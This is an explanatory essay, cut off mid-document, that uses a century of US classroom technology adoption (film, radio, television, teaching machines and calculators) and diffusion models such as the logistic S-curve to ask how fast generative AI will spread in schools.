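# What a century of classroom technology adoption predicts about how fast AI will spread

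## How the spread of a technology through schools is measured

Over the past century, schools in the United States have adopted film, radio, television, pocket calculators, desktop computers, the internet, laptops and tablets. Since late 2022 they have also had to deal with generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that produce text, code or images on request. Researchers and government agencies surveyed schools about many of these technologies as they spread. Schools have a reputation for adopting technology slowly. If past classroom technologies did spread slowly, is there reason to expect the same of AI?

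Using the history of classroom technology to predict how fast AI will spread means treating earlier technologies as a reference class, a set of past cases used to forecast a new one. The usual objection is that students brought AI into school themselves, on phones and laptops they already had, whereas somebody had to buy the film projector. How much this objection matters depends on what "spread" means, because a survey can count a projector as adopted whether it is used every week or kept in a cupboard.

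### Three things that go by the name of adoption

Availability means the technology is present in a school or classroom, whether or not anyone uses it. Use means a teacher or student uses it. A figure for use is nearly useless unless it includes how often the technology is used and for what purpose. Integration means the school has changed its rules, training, lessons or assessment to take account of the technology.

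A hypothetical school has fifty teachers, each in a separate classroom. The school has put computers in 48 of the rooms. Thirty teachers used them in a lesson at least once last year, and ten use them every week. Three teach a course whose lessons and exams the school rewrote because students now have computers. Adoption at this school is 96%, 60%, 20% or 6%, depending on which of these is counted. A national survey that asked principals only whether their school had a computer would give a fifth answer, because it would count the whole school as an adopter.

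Comparing one kind of figure with another is misleading. A free website is available almost everywhere on the day of its release, in any school that has an internet connection and doesn't block the site. Comparing AI with projectors on availability alone would therefore show AI spreading faster, even if no teacher had yet used it in a lesson.

Purchases also tend to make the news. Education Week (1995) contrasted "media time", in which reporters announced an imminent revolution in teaching as districts bought computers in the early 1980s, with the slower "practitioner time". Even real use can leave a school much as it was. In *An Exploratory Study of School District Adaptation*, Berman, McLaughlin and colleagues (1979) examined five districts to explain why districts so often "innovate" without changing significantly. They attributed this to staff adapting a new practice, as they put it in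 place, until it reinforces the existing pattern of work. The adaptation then helps the district resist change while still believing that it is changing.

### The S-curve and its arithmetic

Researchers on diffusion, the spread of new ideas and tools through a population, usually plot the share that has adopted against time. The plot tends to form an S-curve: a slow start, a fast middle, then a levelling off at some ceiling. The simplest equation with this shape is the logistic:

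p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here p is the share that has adopted the technology by time t, m is the date when that share reaches one half, and r sets how steeply it climbs. The share grows at the rate r × p × (1 − p), so growth depends both on how many people already have the technology and can pass it on, and on how many have yet to adopt it. Growth is fastest at the halfway point because few people have the technology at the start and few are left to adopt it at the end.

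Two surveys are enough to find r. The trick is to look at the ratio of adopters to holdouts, p/(1 − p), because on a logistic curve this ratio multiplies by the same factor every year. Suppose a survey finds 20% of teachers using some device weekly, and the same survey finds 50% three years later. At 20% there is one user for every four holdouts, a ratio of 0.25, and at 50% the ratio is 1. It has quadrupled in three years, so r is ln(4)/3, or about 0.46 a year. In general:

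r = [ln(p₂/(1 − p₂)) − ln(p₁/(1 − p₁))] / (t₂ − t₁)

The speed of adoption can be measured by the 10-to-90 time, the number of years a technology takes to go from 10% to 90% on a stated measure. Over that period the same ratio rises 81-fold, from 1/9 to 9, which takes ln(81)/r years, or about 4.39/r. For the invented device, this is nine and a half years. The same calculation works on real data, such as the federal counts of classrooms with internet access that began in 1994.

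A logistic curve can be fitted to any two survey results, so a third survey is needed to show whether the spread is logistic. The 10-to-90 time also leaves out the time before adoption reaches 10 percent. The adoption lag includes it, since it runs from when a technology comes on the market to when it reaches a stated level of availability, use or integration. A device that few schools adopt for twenty years, but that then spreads through most of them in five, has a long lag and a short 10-to-90 time.

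The ceiling is a more serious problem. The formula above assumes that adoption will eventually reach 100%, but many technologies stop well short of that, and two survey points are not enough to show where the ceiling is. For the device that went from 20% to 50% in three years, the formula predicts 90% in a little under five more years. But if only 60% of teachers have subjects in which the device is any help, 50% is already five-sixths of the ceiling, so growth is nearly over and adoption will never reach 90%. The estimate of speed also changes, because the 10-to-90 time measured against the 60% ceiling is under six years.

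Ceilings can also move. *Toward a new AI winter* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) models booms and busts in technology by having each technology grow logistically towards its own ceiling, which rises as related technologies develop. This approach would suit classroom software, because its ceiling depends on how many students have a device to run it on. A logistic curve also never falls, so it can't show people giving up a technology.

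The logistic curve also doesn't explain where the first adopters come from. In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass addressed this with a model that includes two kinds of pressure to adopt. Some people adopt because of outside influence, such as advertising, a sales visit or a government grant, and this pressure is the same however many others have adopted. Others imitate, and the pressure on them grows with the number of adopters. The Bass model reduces to the logistic when imitation is the only influence, but with outside influence alone the curve is steepest on the first day and flattens from then on.

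A study of doctors in four Illinois cities in the 1950s, retold by the sociologist Everett Rogers in the third edition of his textbook *Diffusion of Innovations* (Rogers, 1983), shows the two influences. The doctors got plenty of information about a new antibiotic from medical journals and from drug company salesmen, who also handed out free samples. This made them aware of the drug, but the average doctor began prescribing it only after hearing from colleagues who had tried it. Almost all the opinion leaders, the doctors whom several others named as friends, had adopted the drug by the eighth of the seventeen months studied, and adoption among the rest took off at about that point.

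People who argue that AI breaks the historical pattern often express the difference as a multiple. Roman and Bertolotti cite a 2025 study by Phillips of administrators, faculty, staff and students at one American university, in which AI adoption outpaced classical diffusion benchmarks by a factor of 2.34. Such a multiple is useful only to the extent that both figures measure adoption in the same way. If the AI figure counts people who have tried a chatbot and the benchmark counts institutions that have bought equipment, 2.34 compares use with availability.

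### Mort's half-century

Research on how fast schools change is older than most diffusion research. In the 1920s and 1930s, Paul Mort, at Teachers College, Columbia University, began by asking whether local control of school spending made schools readier to try new things. His group mostly mailed questionnaires to superintendents and principals and treated each school system as one case. As Mark Warford notes in *Reforms and Innovation in Education* (2017), Mort and Francis Cornell published their study of Pennsylvania schools in 1941. That was two years before Ryan and Gross published their study of hybrid seed corn in Iowa, which became the template for later diffusion research.

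In *The Process of Effecting Change*, a survey of the field, the military psychologist McClelland (1968) reported that Mort and Cornell had found that a practice such as the kindergarten took about fifty years to spread completely, and that more than fifteen years passed before 3% of schools had adopted it. In 1953 Mort said that "the average American school lags 25 years behind the best practice." The two figures are compatible, since a symmetrical S-curve that takes fifty years from end to end reaches its middle at twenty-five.

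Mort's figures also allow a rough estimate of the 10-to-90 time. A logistic curve never reaches 100%, so "complete" adoption at year 50 has to mean something slightly less. If adoption was 3% at year 15 and "complete" means 97%, the 10-to-90 time is about 22 years; if "complete" means 99%, it is about 19. More than half of the 50 years therefore falls in the slow start before 10% and the long tail after 90%. The kindergarten also succeeded, whereas a practice that stalled at 5% of schools has no completion date and can't be included in an average of completion times. Estimates like Mort's therefore make schools look quicker to adopt new ideas than they generally are.

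Farmers and doctors adopted new practices faster than schools did. By McClelland's figures, Iowa farmers took about fifteen years to adopt hybrid corn, and doctors took about two to adopt the new drug. One possible reason is that farmers can decide for themselves. Rogers observed, though not to explain the gap in speed, that "teachers, unlike farmers, work in organizations": a farmer who wants to try a new seed can plant it, but most teachers and school administrators depend on a group's agreement or a decision made above them. Farmers also had agricultural extension workers to bring them the results of research. McClelland, drawing on other scholars, listed the lack of such a go-between among the obstacles in schools. Other obstacles included goals too vague to show whether a new practice had worked, and exposure to parents, school boards and prominent locals, which made superintendents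 cautious. In the Teachers College studies, spending per pupil was the best single predictor of how readily a school system took up new practices.

A clear advantage is not enough to make an organisation adopt an idea. Rogers (2003) gave the example of scurvy in the British Navy. In 1601 a captain gave lemon juice to the sailors on one of his four ships. They stayed healthy, while 110 of the 278 men on the other three had died by halfway through the voyage. The Navy did not adopt citrus until 1795. It readily accepted new ships and guns in the meantime, so it was not simply hostile to novelty. Scurvy disappeared from its ships as soon as it adopted citrus.

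That last detail matters for schools because it suggests that an order from above could make up for a slow decision with a fast rollout. Rogers expected mandates to speed adoption. Michael Fullan and Warford have argued that in education mandates slow it, while the introduction to *Reforms and Innovation in Education* says they can do either. They may disagree partly because they are measuring different things. A superintendent can make a new textbook available in every classroom by September, but teachers still decide whether to teach from it, and an unwelcome order could make them less likely to do so.

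### Carlson's five years

The best-known exception to Mort's estimate came from Richard Carlson's 1965 study of modern mathematics, the new school syllabus of the late 1950s. Carlson interviewed all 38 school superintendents in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, and asked each one what year they had adopted it and which superintendents were their best friends. *Diffusion of Innovations* gives the running count of adopters, which can be used to test the logistic formula. The right-hand column below comes from a logistic curve fixed by the 1959 and 1962 counts alone.

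| End of year | Superintendents who had adopted | Share of the 38 | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 1 | 3% | 1.3 |
| 1959 | 5 | 13% | 5 |
| 1960 | 15 | 39% | 14.9 |
| 1961 | 27 | 71% | 27.8 |
| 1962 | 35 | 92% | 35 |
| 1963 | 38 | 100% | 37.2 |

The curve's count of superintendents is always off by less than one. Its growth rate, r, is about 1.45 a year, so adoption takes about three years to rise from 10% to 90%.

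The first adopter travelled widely outside Pittsburgh, but Carlson's friendship data show that none of the other 37 superintendents talked with him, and his example influenced none of them. Adoption rose quickly in 1959 and 1960, after a clique of six superintendents, including the county's three main opinion leaders, had joined in. In Bass's terms, the first adopter responded to outside influence, while most of the later ones imitated those who had already adopted.

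Comparing Carlson's five years with Mort's fifty gives a tenfold acceleration, which is probably an overstatement because the two figures differ in coverage and starting point. The kindergarten figure covers the whole country, while Carlson's counts come from one metropolitan county. Mort's fifty years also include the fifteen or so that a practice took to reach 3% of schools, whereas Carlson's series starts at 3%, with one superintendent in 38. From 3% onwards, the comparison is five years against thirty-five, or three years against about twenty for the rise from 10% to 90%. That is still roughly a sevenfold difference, far too large to be explained by rounding.

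Modern mathematics was a difficult change for schools, but it had a sponsor. On a five-step scale of difficulty that McClelland borrowed from Robert Chin, a new elementary mathematics curriculum is an example of the fourth step, a fundamental restructuring. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, public dissatisfaction with American schools drew the federal government into promoting new practices, and the National Science Foundation pushed modern mathematics hard. Driver training, which insurance companies and car makers backed, took eighteen years to spread, from 1935 to 1953. Mort's half-century had therefore failed as a general rule by the early 1960s, though it may still be a fair guide to practices that nobody with money is promoting.

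Carlson's evidence also has a weakness, because it relies on the superintendents' memories. In the Illinois study, many doctors reported taking up the drug earlier than pharmacy records indicated, though the researchers checked only a tenth of the records and may have missed the first prescriptions. If the doctors misremembered, the superintendents in Allegheny County may have too. The superintendents also gave the year they decided to adopt modern mathematics, so the 38 interviews can't establish how many teachers were teaching it by 1963, or how much of it they taught. Carlson recognized that adoption could mean different things in different schools. In a 1968 remark that Warford quotes, he called school people "quite prone to modify new practices" as they adopt them, and observed that "team teaching" in one school system was very different from "team teaching" in another.

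## Film, radio, television and teaching machines, 1910s to 1970s

A superintendent could adopt modern mathematics by buying new textbooks and sending teachers on a course, but film required a projector, a room the school could darken and a steady supply of reels. Film's promoters also made much bigger promises.

### Film

Thomas Edison, whose company made film projectors, spent more than a decade telling reporters that film would replace schoolbooks. Muninn's *Thomas Edison's Education Predictions* (2025) collects these statements, many of which he made while promoting a home projector. In July 1913 he said that books would "soon be obsolete in the public schools" and that the school system would change completely within ten years. In November 1922 he made the forecast that historians usually quote, that film would "supplant largely, if not entirely" the use of textbooks within a few years.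 He said schoolbooks were about 2% efficient and thought film could reach 100%, but he didn't explain what he was measuring. In February 1925 he admitted that film had so far been used mainly for entertainment and that educators had "failed to respond". He then predicted that textbooks would last only another ten years, which moved his deadline from 1923 to 1935.

In 1922 The Educational Screen, a magazine about film in teaching, called Edison's earlier claim a "pompous absurdity". It preferred a more cautious interview from that spring, in which he said the educational film would come "about ten years from now, maybe". His reasoning in that interview was better than his forecasts. He said that the electric light had taken about six years to introduce and that people had taken eight to treat the typewriter seriously. He expected boards of education, teachers and textbook publishers to get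 in the way.

In 1911 Edison proposed renting films to schools for $8 a week, and joked that nobody could hire much of a teacher for that. The projector was the larger expense. Falvey (1948), in *Projection equipment in Massachusetts high schools*, averaged manufacturers' list prices and got $431 for a sound projector, a little under $6,000 in today's money, and $176 for a silent one. Schools also had little worth showing. According to TIME's *Education* (1937), most of the 10,000 "educational" films then in circulation were dull, amateurish or out of date. Producers thought too few schools had projectors to justify making better films, and the shortage of good films discouraged schools from buying projectors. Hollywood's trade association provided $50,000 to search its members' vaults for usable material, and a Rockefeller foundation gave $75,000 to test extracts from old features in classrooms.

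Several surveys counted projectors, and their results look very inconsistent. The earliest count below comes from *Futures That Never Happened*, an essay by the education historians Tyack and Hansot (1985). The 1941 figures come from a federal Commerce Department survey summarised in *The Audio-Visual Handbook* (1942). The last column is calculated by division.

| Year | Projectors | Compared with | Projectors for each | Source |
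|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1936 | about 6,450 | 21,000 school districts | 0.3 | Tyack and Hansot |
| 1937 | 10,000 schoolhouses with at least one | 300,000 schoolhouses | 0.03 | TIME |
| 1941 | 14,890 | about 17,500 high schools and colleges | 0.85 | *The Audio-Visual Handbook* |
| 1948 | 107 | 70 Massachusetts high schools | 1.5 | Falvey |

Most of the apparent jump between 1937 and 1941 comes from a change in the denominator. The 300,000 schoolhouses included many small rural schools, which the 1941 survey left out. The 1936 ratio is also doubtful. *The Use of Visual Equipment in Elementary and Secondary Schools* (1937), an article by the director of the 1936 national survey, reports that about 9,000 school systems replied. The 6,450 projectors probably belonged to those systems, which would mean 0.7 projectors per system.

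Sound projectors did multiply. Tyack and Hansot's count for 1936 is only 450, while high schools and colleges alone reported 7,207 in a 1941 survey funded by film distributors and projector makers. Tyack and Hansot point out that the 1936 count did not show how many of the machines worked or how many schools used them regularly.

Falvey also asked the 70 high schools how many projectors they would consider adequate. They had 82 sound projectors and wanted 97, or about 1.4 per school. Even with that many, a school would have had only one or two for all its classes, so film could not have been part of most lessons. By 1948 these schools had most of the projectors they wanted, but they wanted far fewer than Edison had in mind.

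Evidence on use is thinner. The 1936 survey asked schools only whether they used each kind of teaching aid often, sometimes or never. *The Audio-Visual Handbook* reported that schools made more use of aids that needed no machine, such as wall maps and mounted pictures, than of film or radio. In a survey published by the magazine See and Hear (1945), 386 respondents said teachers did not get the maximum value from films, while 139 said they did. More respondents also said that teachers failed to preview each film than said that teachers did so.

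Teachers had some reason to be lukewarm. The *Handbook* announced in 1942 that the shortage of good sound films was over, but *A Report to Educators on Teaching Films Survey* (1948) still found too few that "command the respect of the teachers". It called for hundreds of new films, made with a better understanding of teaching. Some of the existing films were advertisements, and 9% of high-school teachers in the survey objected to excessive advertising, compared with 2% in elementary schools, where sponsored films were less common.

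### Radio

Radio avoided much of film's expense. A school needed no reels or darkened room, and one without electricity could run a cheap receiver on batteries. From the mid-1920s, "schools of the air" broadcast series of lessons for particular grades, timed to the school year. Sears, Roebuck paid for the first, in Chicago. Its schoolmaster, Ben Darrow, then started the Ohio School of the Air in January 1929 with money from the Payne Fund, a foundation, according to Current's *Tuning out education*. The state legislature later took over the cost. The networks NBC and CBS ran national programmes at their own expense, partly to fend off proposals that the government reserve channels for education.

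In *Radio the Assistant Teacher*, Darrow (1932) supposed that radio could make schools 5% more effective, which he called "a most conservative estimate", and valued the gain at $100 million a year. His forecast was more modest than Edison's, but he had no measurements to support the 5%. Others still made sweeping forecasts like Edison's. Gizmodo's *Movies Will Replace Textbooks (1922)* quotes a history of technological hype in which a forecaster in 1945 imagined radios becoming as common in classrooms as blackboards.

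By 1949, 95% of American families owned a radio, according to Olson (1949) in *Education on the Air*, but schools were far behind. Tyack and Hansot cite a 1936 count of about 11,000 radios in schools, roughly one for every two districts. Researchers in the early 1940s estimated that school broadcasts had never reached more than a tenth of the country's students. A six-year study sponsored by the Federal Communications Commission concluded in 1943 that radio "remains a stepchild in education", a judgment that the education historian Larry Cuban made well known in *Teachers and Machines* (1986).

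Much of the difficulty with classroom radio was practical. A contributor to *Education by Radio* (1932) listed the high cost of early equipment, the lack of trained specialists and the Depression, along with uncertainty about results. Timetables were a problem even for schools with good receivers. A class that had history at eleven could not use a live broadcast at half past nine, and *The Audio-Visual Handbook* concluded that schools could never standardise their lessons enough to fix this. It proposed recording the best programmes instead. In the mid-1940s, teachers writing in *Film and Radio Guide* got around poor sets and "rigid bell schedules" by having students listen at home and discuss the programme in class.

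The Wisconsin School of the Air did far better than the national figures would suggest. The state university broadcast lessons from Madison in music, art and science for one-room schools, where most teachers had no training in those subjects. Teachers registered their classes, so the station could count its audience, while other stations guessed. By its count, it reached 25% of the state's pupils up to eighth grade in 1938–39 and 54% in 1953–54.

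Those percentages are rough. The forms counted course registrations, and the totals for children appear to be registrations divided by an assumed number of courses per child (three in both of those years, two and a half from 1959–60). Registrations per pupil, which don't depend on that assumption, more than doubled from 0.75 in 1938–39 to about 1.6 in 1953–54, a period when school radio was supposedly dying, then fell to 0.9 by 1970–71. A class that registered may not have listened every week. In British Columbia, school broadcasting lasted from 1927 to 1984, the period that *A Modern Box of Magic* covers.

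By 1972, American educational radio had largely stopped teaching schoolchildren. Programmes for classrooms and for training teachers made up 2.7% of the hours that 121 public radio stations broadcast that year, according to Suppes and Searle's *Survey of the Instructional Use of Radio, Television, and Computers* (1976).

### Television

Television had a richer sponsor, the Ford Foundation, and a more urgent purpose, because the postwar baby boom had left schools short of teachers. The foundation hoped that one good teacher on a screen could serve many classrooms. With an offshoot, the Fund for the Advancement of Education, it paid for much of the early equipment and programming. In the 1960s it also helped pay for aircraft that circled over Indiana and broadcast recorded lessons to schools across the Midwest.

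Few schools elsewhere spent much of their own money on television. A 1961 study cited by Tyack and Hansot found only 1.65 television sets per district after a decade of publicity. Suppes and Searle report that around 1970, school television cost about $12 million a year, or about 0.02% of the $58 billion spent on American schools.

The schools of Washington County, Maryland, around Hagerstown, took classroom television furthest on the mainland. They began transmitting lessons in 1956 and reached every grade in every school by 1960. Suppes and Searle put the average student's viewing at 117 hours in 1972, somewhat below the 1968 peak. That is about 11% of class time in a school year of 180 six-hour days. An evaluation found that rural pupils, who had been a quarter to half a grade behind those in town, caught up within three years. Trotter (1999), in *Technology and Its Continual Rise and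 Fall*, writes that schools which tried television quietly dropped it when the grants ran out, but Hagerstown's system was still running in 1976.

Researchers also had far more evidence about how well television taught than they had ever had about film. Suppes and Searle reproduce a tally of 421 comparisons between televised and ordinary teaching, of which 308 found no significant difference, 63 favored television and 50 favored ordinary teaching. This was good news for officials trying to staff schools during a teacher shortage, but teachers who already had a class and a lesson plan stood to gain very little from television and had to fit their day around the broadcast.

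Some teachers supported instructional television in general but did not want it in their own classrooms. In *A Comparative Study of Selected Elementary School Teachers' and Administrators' Attitudes*, nearly 90% of respondents who had worked with instructional television favoured expanding it in the nation's schools, most of them with reservations, but only 66.8% wanted to keep using it in their own classrooms. Their two main complaints were the extra time and effort it took and the need to follow a course of study that people outside the district had chosen.

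American Samoa, a US territory in the Pacific, had no such gap between approval in principle and use, because its teachers were required to use television for several years. Hack Education (2015) describes the program, drawing on a book by the communications scholar Wilbur Schramm and colleagues. Governor H. Rex Lee found schools with untrained teachers and cast-off mainland textbooks, where annual spending was $50 a pupil, compared with $487 on the mainland. Congress gave about $1.6 million for a television system and $3.2 million for new school buildings. Broadcasts began in October 1964, when only four of the 26 new schools were ready.

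A timetable for seventh and eighth grade from September 1965 has just under two hours of television in a six-hour school day, and the rest of the day was organised around it. Each broadcast came with instructions telling the classroom teacher what to do before, during and after it. Each studio teacher made 10 to 15 programmes a week, and the worksheets often arrived long after the lesson. Every school received the same lesson at the same time, so a class that had not understood fractions moved on with everybody else. Most studio teachers came from the mainland. They taught in English after third grade, to children who spoke Samoan at home, and could use only words that the English course had already introduced.

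President Lyndon Johnson visited a school in American Samoa and declared that Samoan children were learning twice as fast as before. Nobody had taken baseline measurements that could have supported this. In the first systematic opinion survey, conducted in 1972, eight years into the program, 70.6% of fifth graders and 23.5% of twelfth graders said they learned better with television. A review after nine years, *ITV in American Samoa*, found some improvement in English and a very high cost per student, because an expensive system was serving a small population.

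In 1973 officials let teachers decide whether to use the broadcasts. High schools had stopped using them by 1975, and by 1979 a studio that had once made 6,000 programmes a year was producing a single series. Schramm's group concluded that the evidence showed neither success nor failure, "except that it did not accomplish the expected miracle."

In American Samoa, weekly use by teachers went from zero to nearly universal in one school year, held for several years, and then collapsed, so a graph of it would look nothing like an S-curve. This fits both sides of the argument over mandates. Lee's order produced a faster rollout than persuasion could plausibly have achieved, but the use did not last once it was no longer compulsory.

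### Teaching machines and language laboratories

The psychologist B. F. Skinner promoted teaching machines, which gave students one small question at a time and let them check each answer at once. According to the history that Gizmodo quotes, Skinner predicted in the 1960s that these machines and their "programmed instruction" would double what students could learn in a given time. Tyack and Hansot describe the results as ambiguous for both learning and motivation.

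Language laboratories, rooms where students used headphones and tape recorders to listen and repeat, spread with federal funding. The National Defense Education Act of 1958, passed amid alarm over Sputnik, helped schools buy equipment for language teaching, and Tyack and Hansot describe many districts buying laboratories when much more federal money arrived in the late 1960s. They think schools probably ended up using more technology than before, but they also found teachers complaining, as teachers had a century earlier, about broken equipment lying unused in closets. Grants that pay for equipment but not for repairs, tapes and training tend to have this result.

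### Cuban's cycle

Cuban saw one pattern in film, radio and television, and feared that desktop computers would repeat it. Promoters, seldom teachers themselves, predict that a machine will transform the classroom. Researchers lend the claim credibility by showing that students can learn from the machine. Schools buy it, later surveys show that few teachers use it much, and disappointed reformers blame the teachers. Cuban traced the cycle to an "insistent impulse on the part of non-teachers to change classroom practice". He thought it would seem improper for hospital administrators to order surgeons to use a new machine, yet schools usually introduced technology to teachers this way.

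Some independent evidence supports the first half of the cycle. Tyack and Hansot went through fifty years of an index of education journals and found that articles on each new medium rose and fell in waves of four to eight years, each fading as the next cure-all appeared. But article counts measure the enthusiasm of people who write articles, and many teachers went on using film for decades after the journals lost interest in it. Cuban, who taught high-school history before becoming a historian, recalls in *Being Skeptical of Technology* that he used films, filmstrips and overhead projectors daily and weekly.

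Often, the teachers blamed at the end of the cycle for rejecting the machines could not have used them, because they had no projector or a broadcast clashed with the timetable. Money and better engineering could remove such obstacles, and some did disappear. Peter Dirr, a cable-television executive, told Trotter that television became teacher-friendly only in the 1970s, when the video recorder let teachers decide when to show a programme.

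Other objections concerned the teaching itself, and cheaper equipment would not have resolved them. Teachers disliked films that misunderstood how children learn and courses that outsiders had planned. Cuban adds that many believed children learn through their relationship with a teacher, and resented anything that interrupted it. In American Samoa, every classroom had a television set and the school day was built around the broadcasts, but high schools abandoned the broadcasts within two years of getting the choice. Cheaper sets would have made no difference there, although fixed broadcast times were part of the complaint, so the case doesn't perfectly separate objections to the teaching from problems with the equipment.

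For film and radio the balance was probably the reverse. Falvey's high schools, which had projectors, wanted more of them. The Educational Screen said that a 1948 survey of audio equipment had reported the same tendency, with schools that used their machines wanting more and schools with few seeing little need for any, but it conceded that it had no statistics to support this. Schools that had tried the equipment and found it useless would not have wanted more. The pattern suggests that availability and use increased each other, and that many schools never got far enough for that to begin.

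### The tools that stayed

The blackboard was also hyped. Tyack and Hansot quote an admirer who in 1841 ranked its inventor "among the best contributors to learning and science", and it became a standard classroom fixture. Hype does not by itself mean that a technology will fail. Tyack and Hansot also list cheap paper, steel-nib pens, globes, maps and a textbook for each child among the inventions that schools absorbed. Trotter adds the overhead projector and the mimeograph, a duplicating machine that teachers used to print worksheets for a whole class.

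Cuban argues that teachers change their practice when a tool helps them do "what they already decided had to be done". An overhead projector, for example, lets a teacher write for the class while facing it, and the teacher can switch it on at any point in any lesson. This explanation can become circular, because the easiest way to tell whether a tool fits a teacher's routine is to see whether teachers took it up. It is more informative when it is based on features that anyone could have checked beforehand. A teacher using an overhead projector chose the content and the moment of use, and no other class had to change its timetable, whereas somebody else chose the content and the hour of a live television lesson.

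Simplicity is a weaker predictor of adoption. The telephone was simple, cheap and familiar, and it let teachers speak directly to parents, but Trotter notes that it made little impact on schools long after it was common in homes. It didn't suit classrooms that were closed to the outside world and teachers who supervised children all day.

Cuban's list is therefore a lopsided sample of what schools do with new tools. He chose film, radio, television and computers because reformers had "heralded" each, in his publisher's words, as a way to revolutionise teaching. The overhead projector did not qualify because hardly anybody had predicted that it would replace anything. Choosing technologies that broke their promises, and judging each against its own publicity, makes schools look slower than they are. Mort's averages had the opposite bias because they left out practices that stalled. Film failed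 to replace the textbook, but many high schools owned a projector by the 1940s and some teachers used one every week for decades, which would count as a success by the standard applied to the overhead projector.

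## Pocket calculators, 1972 to the 1990s

Students brought pocket calculators into schools whether or not the school had decided anything about them, whereas schools themselves bought the overhead projectors and mimeographs that teachers came to rely on. Justin Reich and Jesse Dukes, writing in Kappan, suggest that the calculator is one of the best mid-twentieth-century examples of an arrival technology, one that enters schools without the school choosing to adopt it. This makes it the closest early precedent for AI.

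### Price and ownership

Pocket calculators first went on sale in Japan in 1970, and Hewlett-Packard's HP-35 followed in 1972. They initially cost hundreds of dollars, but competition brought the cheapest models down to $8 by 1976, according to Everill's *Once It Was Pocket Calculators Altering the Teaching of Math* (2025). A school had paid more than fifty times that for a sound projector in 1948, before adjusting for inflation. TIME reported that about 12 million calculators were sold in 1974. Pendleton wrote in *Calculators in the Classroom* that high-school and college students were buying them "as if they were radios", at a time when some models cost about as much as a textbook.

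A 1975 magazine article cited by Hack Education claimed there was one calculator for every nine Americans. With about three people to a household, that means at most a third of homes had one. Suydam (1981) reports in *Using Calculators in Pre-College Education* that 75% of 9-year-olds, 80% of 13-year-olds and 85% of 17-year-olds owned a calculator or had one available to use, based on the 1977–78 National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal testing programme. Local surveys ranged from 68% of children in a Missouri study to over 90% of households in a Florida one.

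A rise from a third to 80% in three years implies a 10-to-90 time of a little over six years on a logistic curve. This figure is rough because it compares all homes with homes that had school-age children. If fewer than a third of homes had a calculator in 1975, calculators spread even faster.

### Approval without much use

In *Computational Skill Is Passe* (1974), the editorial panel of the journal *The Mathematics Teacher* put seven propositions to a sample of teachers, mathematicians and laymen. Of these, 96% agreed that calculators would allow more realistic problems and so motivate students, but 72% opposed providing every seventh-grader with one. Their objections included cost, theft and the fear that students would use it as a crutch. One respondent pointed out that people don't carry a calculator at all times. The panel called the sample preliminary, so the percentages are only a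 rough guide to opinion. Within four years, whether to provide calculators hardly mattered, because most 13-year-olds already had access to one.

The profession's leaders were quicker to approve of calculators. The National Council of Teachers of Mathematics (NCTM) encouraged classroom use as early as 1974, when few classrooms had one (Ellington, 2000, *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators on Precollege Students in Mathematics Classes*). In 1975 a national advisory committee recommended that students from eighth grade up have calculators for all classwork and exams. In April 1980 NCTM said that mathematics teaching in every grade should make full use of calculators and computers, though it still wanted young children to spend much of their time learning number skills without a calculator. It also asked for new teaching materials and teacher training courses.

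Many more teachers approved of calculators in school than used them in class. In 1979 researchers interviewed 194 randomly chosen teachers in ten Missouri school districts. Suydam reports that 84% thought children should have calculators available in school, but only 35% had ever used them in a mathematics class. The share who had used them ranged from 14% in the primary grades to 62% in senior high school. The *Survey of the Use of Hand Held Calculators in Mathematics Classes* (1977), from British Columbia, gives a higher overall figure of 62%, but it covered only members of a mathematics teachers' association who chose to reply. In 1986, few mathematics teachers in Kansas, and none in the Lawrence school district, regularly used calculators as learning tools, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *25 years ago* (2011).

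NCTM repeated its recommendation at its annual conference in April 1986, and a small group of teachers demonstrated outside the hotel. *Math: Pure and Applied Backed* (Rothman, 1986) reports that one of their signs read "The Button's Nothin' Till the Brain's Trained". But their leader, the textbook publisher John Saxon, said in 1987 that calculators had a place in high school and perhaps in junior high, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Educators Adding Up Benefits of Calculators*.

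The protest was tiny, but Saxon's view was close to the majority's. In a 1979 national survey described by Suydam, 67% of educators and 88% of parents and school board members wanted calculators held back until children had learned the pencil-and-paper methods. State school chiefs were still arguing about this in November 1988, when NCTM asked them to endorse its policy. Mathis (1988) writes in *Using Calculators in Math Courses Doesn't Add Up, Some Chiefs Say* that it was the longest debate of their meeting. The chiefs endorsed the policy only after adding that calculators "should not diminish the importance of gaining computational skills".

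*Calculators and Computers*, the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) report on the 1990 national assessment, shows how little had changed in class. Teachers reported that 47% of fourth-graders and 22% of eighth-graders were never asked to use a calculator in mathematics class. Only 3% of fourth-graders and 19% of eighth-graders could use one freely. But about four in five eighth-graders said they used one at least sometimes for mathematics at home.

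Teachers and students also disagreed about tests. Teachers reported that 34% of eighth-graders could use calculators on tests, but 68% of eighth-graders said they used one at least sometimes on tests or quizzes. Some of the gap may come from quizzes, which the teachers' figure may not cover, and some from students who used calculators without permission.

### What the experiments found

Researchers began running experiments early to test whether calculators make students worse at arithmetic. Ray Hembree, a doctoral student at the University of Tennessee, combined 79 studies in a meta-analysis, which converts their results to a common scale and averages them. He published it in 1986 with his adviser, Donald Dessart. Each study compared students who used calculators with students who learned the same material without them. The studies yielded 529 effect sizes, each measuring the gap between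 two groups relative to the spread of scores.

The fairest way to test the critics' fear is to test students without calculators. *Model for meta-analysis of research in education* (Hembree, 1984) reported that on such tests, average students who had learned with calculators did better at both pencil-and-paper arithmetic and problem solving. The exception was fourth grade, where sustained calculator use appeared to damage basic skills. Ellington adds that students of high and low ability neither gained nor lost on these tests. When students could use calculators on the test, those of low and average ability did better at both kinds of task. Calculator users in every grade also had a better attitude to mathematics.

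The studies included few children below third grade, the group critics most wanted to keep from using calculators. Ellington's own analysis of 53 studies from 1984 to 2000 found a smaller benefit. On tests without calculators, average students up to eighth grade who had used them were no better or worse at basic operations than those who had not.

There is little sign that this evidence sped up acceptance. NCTM had endorsed calculators years before the 1986 review appeared. Suydam concluded in 1979 that calculators did no harm to children who had already learned the basics, and complained two years later that many people ignored the research. In the Missouri interviews, 43% of teachers expected calculators to make students worse at computing. According to Ellington's summary, a 1982 review concluded that teachers did not know about the studies showing otherwise.

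Advocates could cite the 1986 review, and NCES listed it among the references in its report on the 1990 assessment. But most of the public argument was about the age at which children should start using calculators, and an average across 79 studies could not settle that. The fourth-grade result gave some support to those who urged caution.

### Why examinations came last

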